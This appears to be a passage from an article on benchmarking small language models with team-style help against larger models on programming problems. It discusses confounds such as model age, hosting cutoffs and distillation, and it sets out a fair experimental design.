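The headline compares the models by size, but only the smaller models' size is public. Fable 5 probably has far more than 27 billion parameters, since it costs far more per token and scores higher with one call, but neither fact shows how many more. A comparison like this can show that a cheap model with help matches an expensive one, but not how many parameters the help replaces.

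A model's age can matter more than its size. Gao and colleagues also tested Qwen3.6-35B, an older 35-billion-parameter model from the same company. With one call and reasoning switched on, it solved 25% of the problems, compared with 63.0% for the newer and smaller Qwen3.8-27B. Neither score involves a team, so someone who compared a team using the new model with the old model alone would credit the team with progress that came from better training.

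Qwen3.8-27B is newer than Qwen3.6-35B and also larger when measured by active parameters. It uses all 27 billion of its parameters, while Qwen3.6-35B has only about 3 billion active.

The computers that ran the models also affected the scores. Qwen3.6-35B ran through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosting companies. On 48 of the 100 problems, a hosting company cut off the model's answer at about 32,000 tokens, although the researchers had asked for up to 128,000. With reasoning switched off, the model wrote less and its score rose to 35%.

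Other requests stalled or returned an error, and the researchers counted these as wrong answers. They found that the choice of host was the main source of variation between runs, so they tested each of their four main models on one fixed host. The Opus 5 team's 91% score comes from a single pass on the earlier set-up, so it is less reliable than the others.

A small model's ability may also come from a larger model. In *MapCoder-Lite* (2025), researchers collected the work of strong models that played different roles in a programming team, such as planner and debugger. They kept only the examples that led to a program passing all its tests, and used them to train a 7-billion-parameter model with a small set of extra weights for each role. It performed nearly as well as systems built on 32-billion-parameter models.

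*MindForge* describes similar training for Qwen3.6-27B, with GLM-5.2 as the teacher. GLM-5.2 rebuilt existing programs from scratch, and the smaller model learned from records of that work.

A small model trained on examples from a larger one is still cheap to use, which may be all that matters to a buyer. But when it beats a large model, its performance comes partly from the larger model used to produce those examples, so feedback and instructions have not replaced the larger model's parameters. The GVS5H experiment did not change Qwen's weights, so the team's improvement over a single call does not have this problem. Qwen's score with a single call may still be partly due to larger models.

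### A fair design

A fair test of size would start with two models from the same family and generation, with published parameter counts and similar training. Each model would attempt the problems both with and without the aid. Suppose the results were as follows, in per cent:

| | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 70 | 90 |
| Large model | 88 | 94 |

In these invented scores, the small model with help beats the large one without it, help adds 20 points to the small model's score and 6 to the large one's, and the large model still leads by 4 points when both have help. The GVS5H experiment provides only three of the four corresponding scores for Qwen and Fable 5, so it can support only the first of these conclusions.

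All four conditions should have the same budget per problem, because otherwise the aided model might win only because it wrote more. A model without the aid would spend its whole budget on independent attempts and use the same sample tests to choose among them.

At the prices in the GVS5H experiment, a Fable 5 team would cost about $2.10 per problem if using a team raised Fable 5's costs by as much as it raised Terra's. For the same money, Fable 5 alone could make three calls, Qwen3.8-27B alone could make ten, and the Qwen team could try the whole problem four times. In each case, researchers would have to choose one of the resulting programs without looking at the hidden tests.

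The best choice can change as the budget grows, so the experiment should repeat the comparison at several budgets and report arithmetic, memory use, time, tokens and dollars for each. A reader with one home computer and a company with a thousand users could then each look at the measure that matters to them.

The problems should be newer than the training data of both models. *LiveCodeBench Pro* draws on major programming contests and keeps adding problems for this reason. It would also help to use several programming languages, because a model that leads in Python often does not lead in others. Whoever designs the prompts and the harness should use separate practice problems, to avoid accidentally tailoring them to the test.

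The sample tests can guide both models, but the researchers should run the hidden tests only once, on the program submitted in each condition. Before that, they should check the grader on programs known to be right or wrong that read their input in different ways. They should also keep each model on the same host and repeat any request that fails because of the network.

The number of problems needed depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. For two scores of about 90%, an experiment would need roughly 500 problems to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 5 points, and roughly 3,100 to detect a gap of 2 points. Giving both models the same problems would reduce these numbers if the models tend to fail on the same ones.
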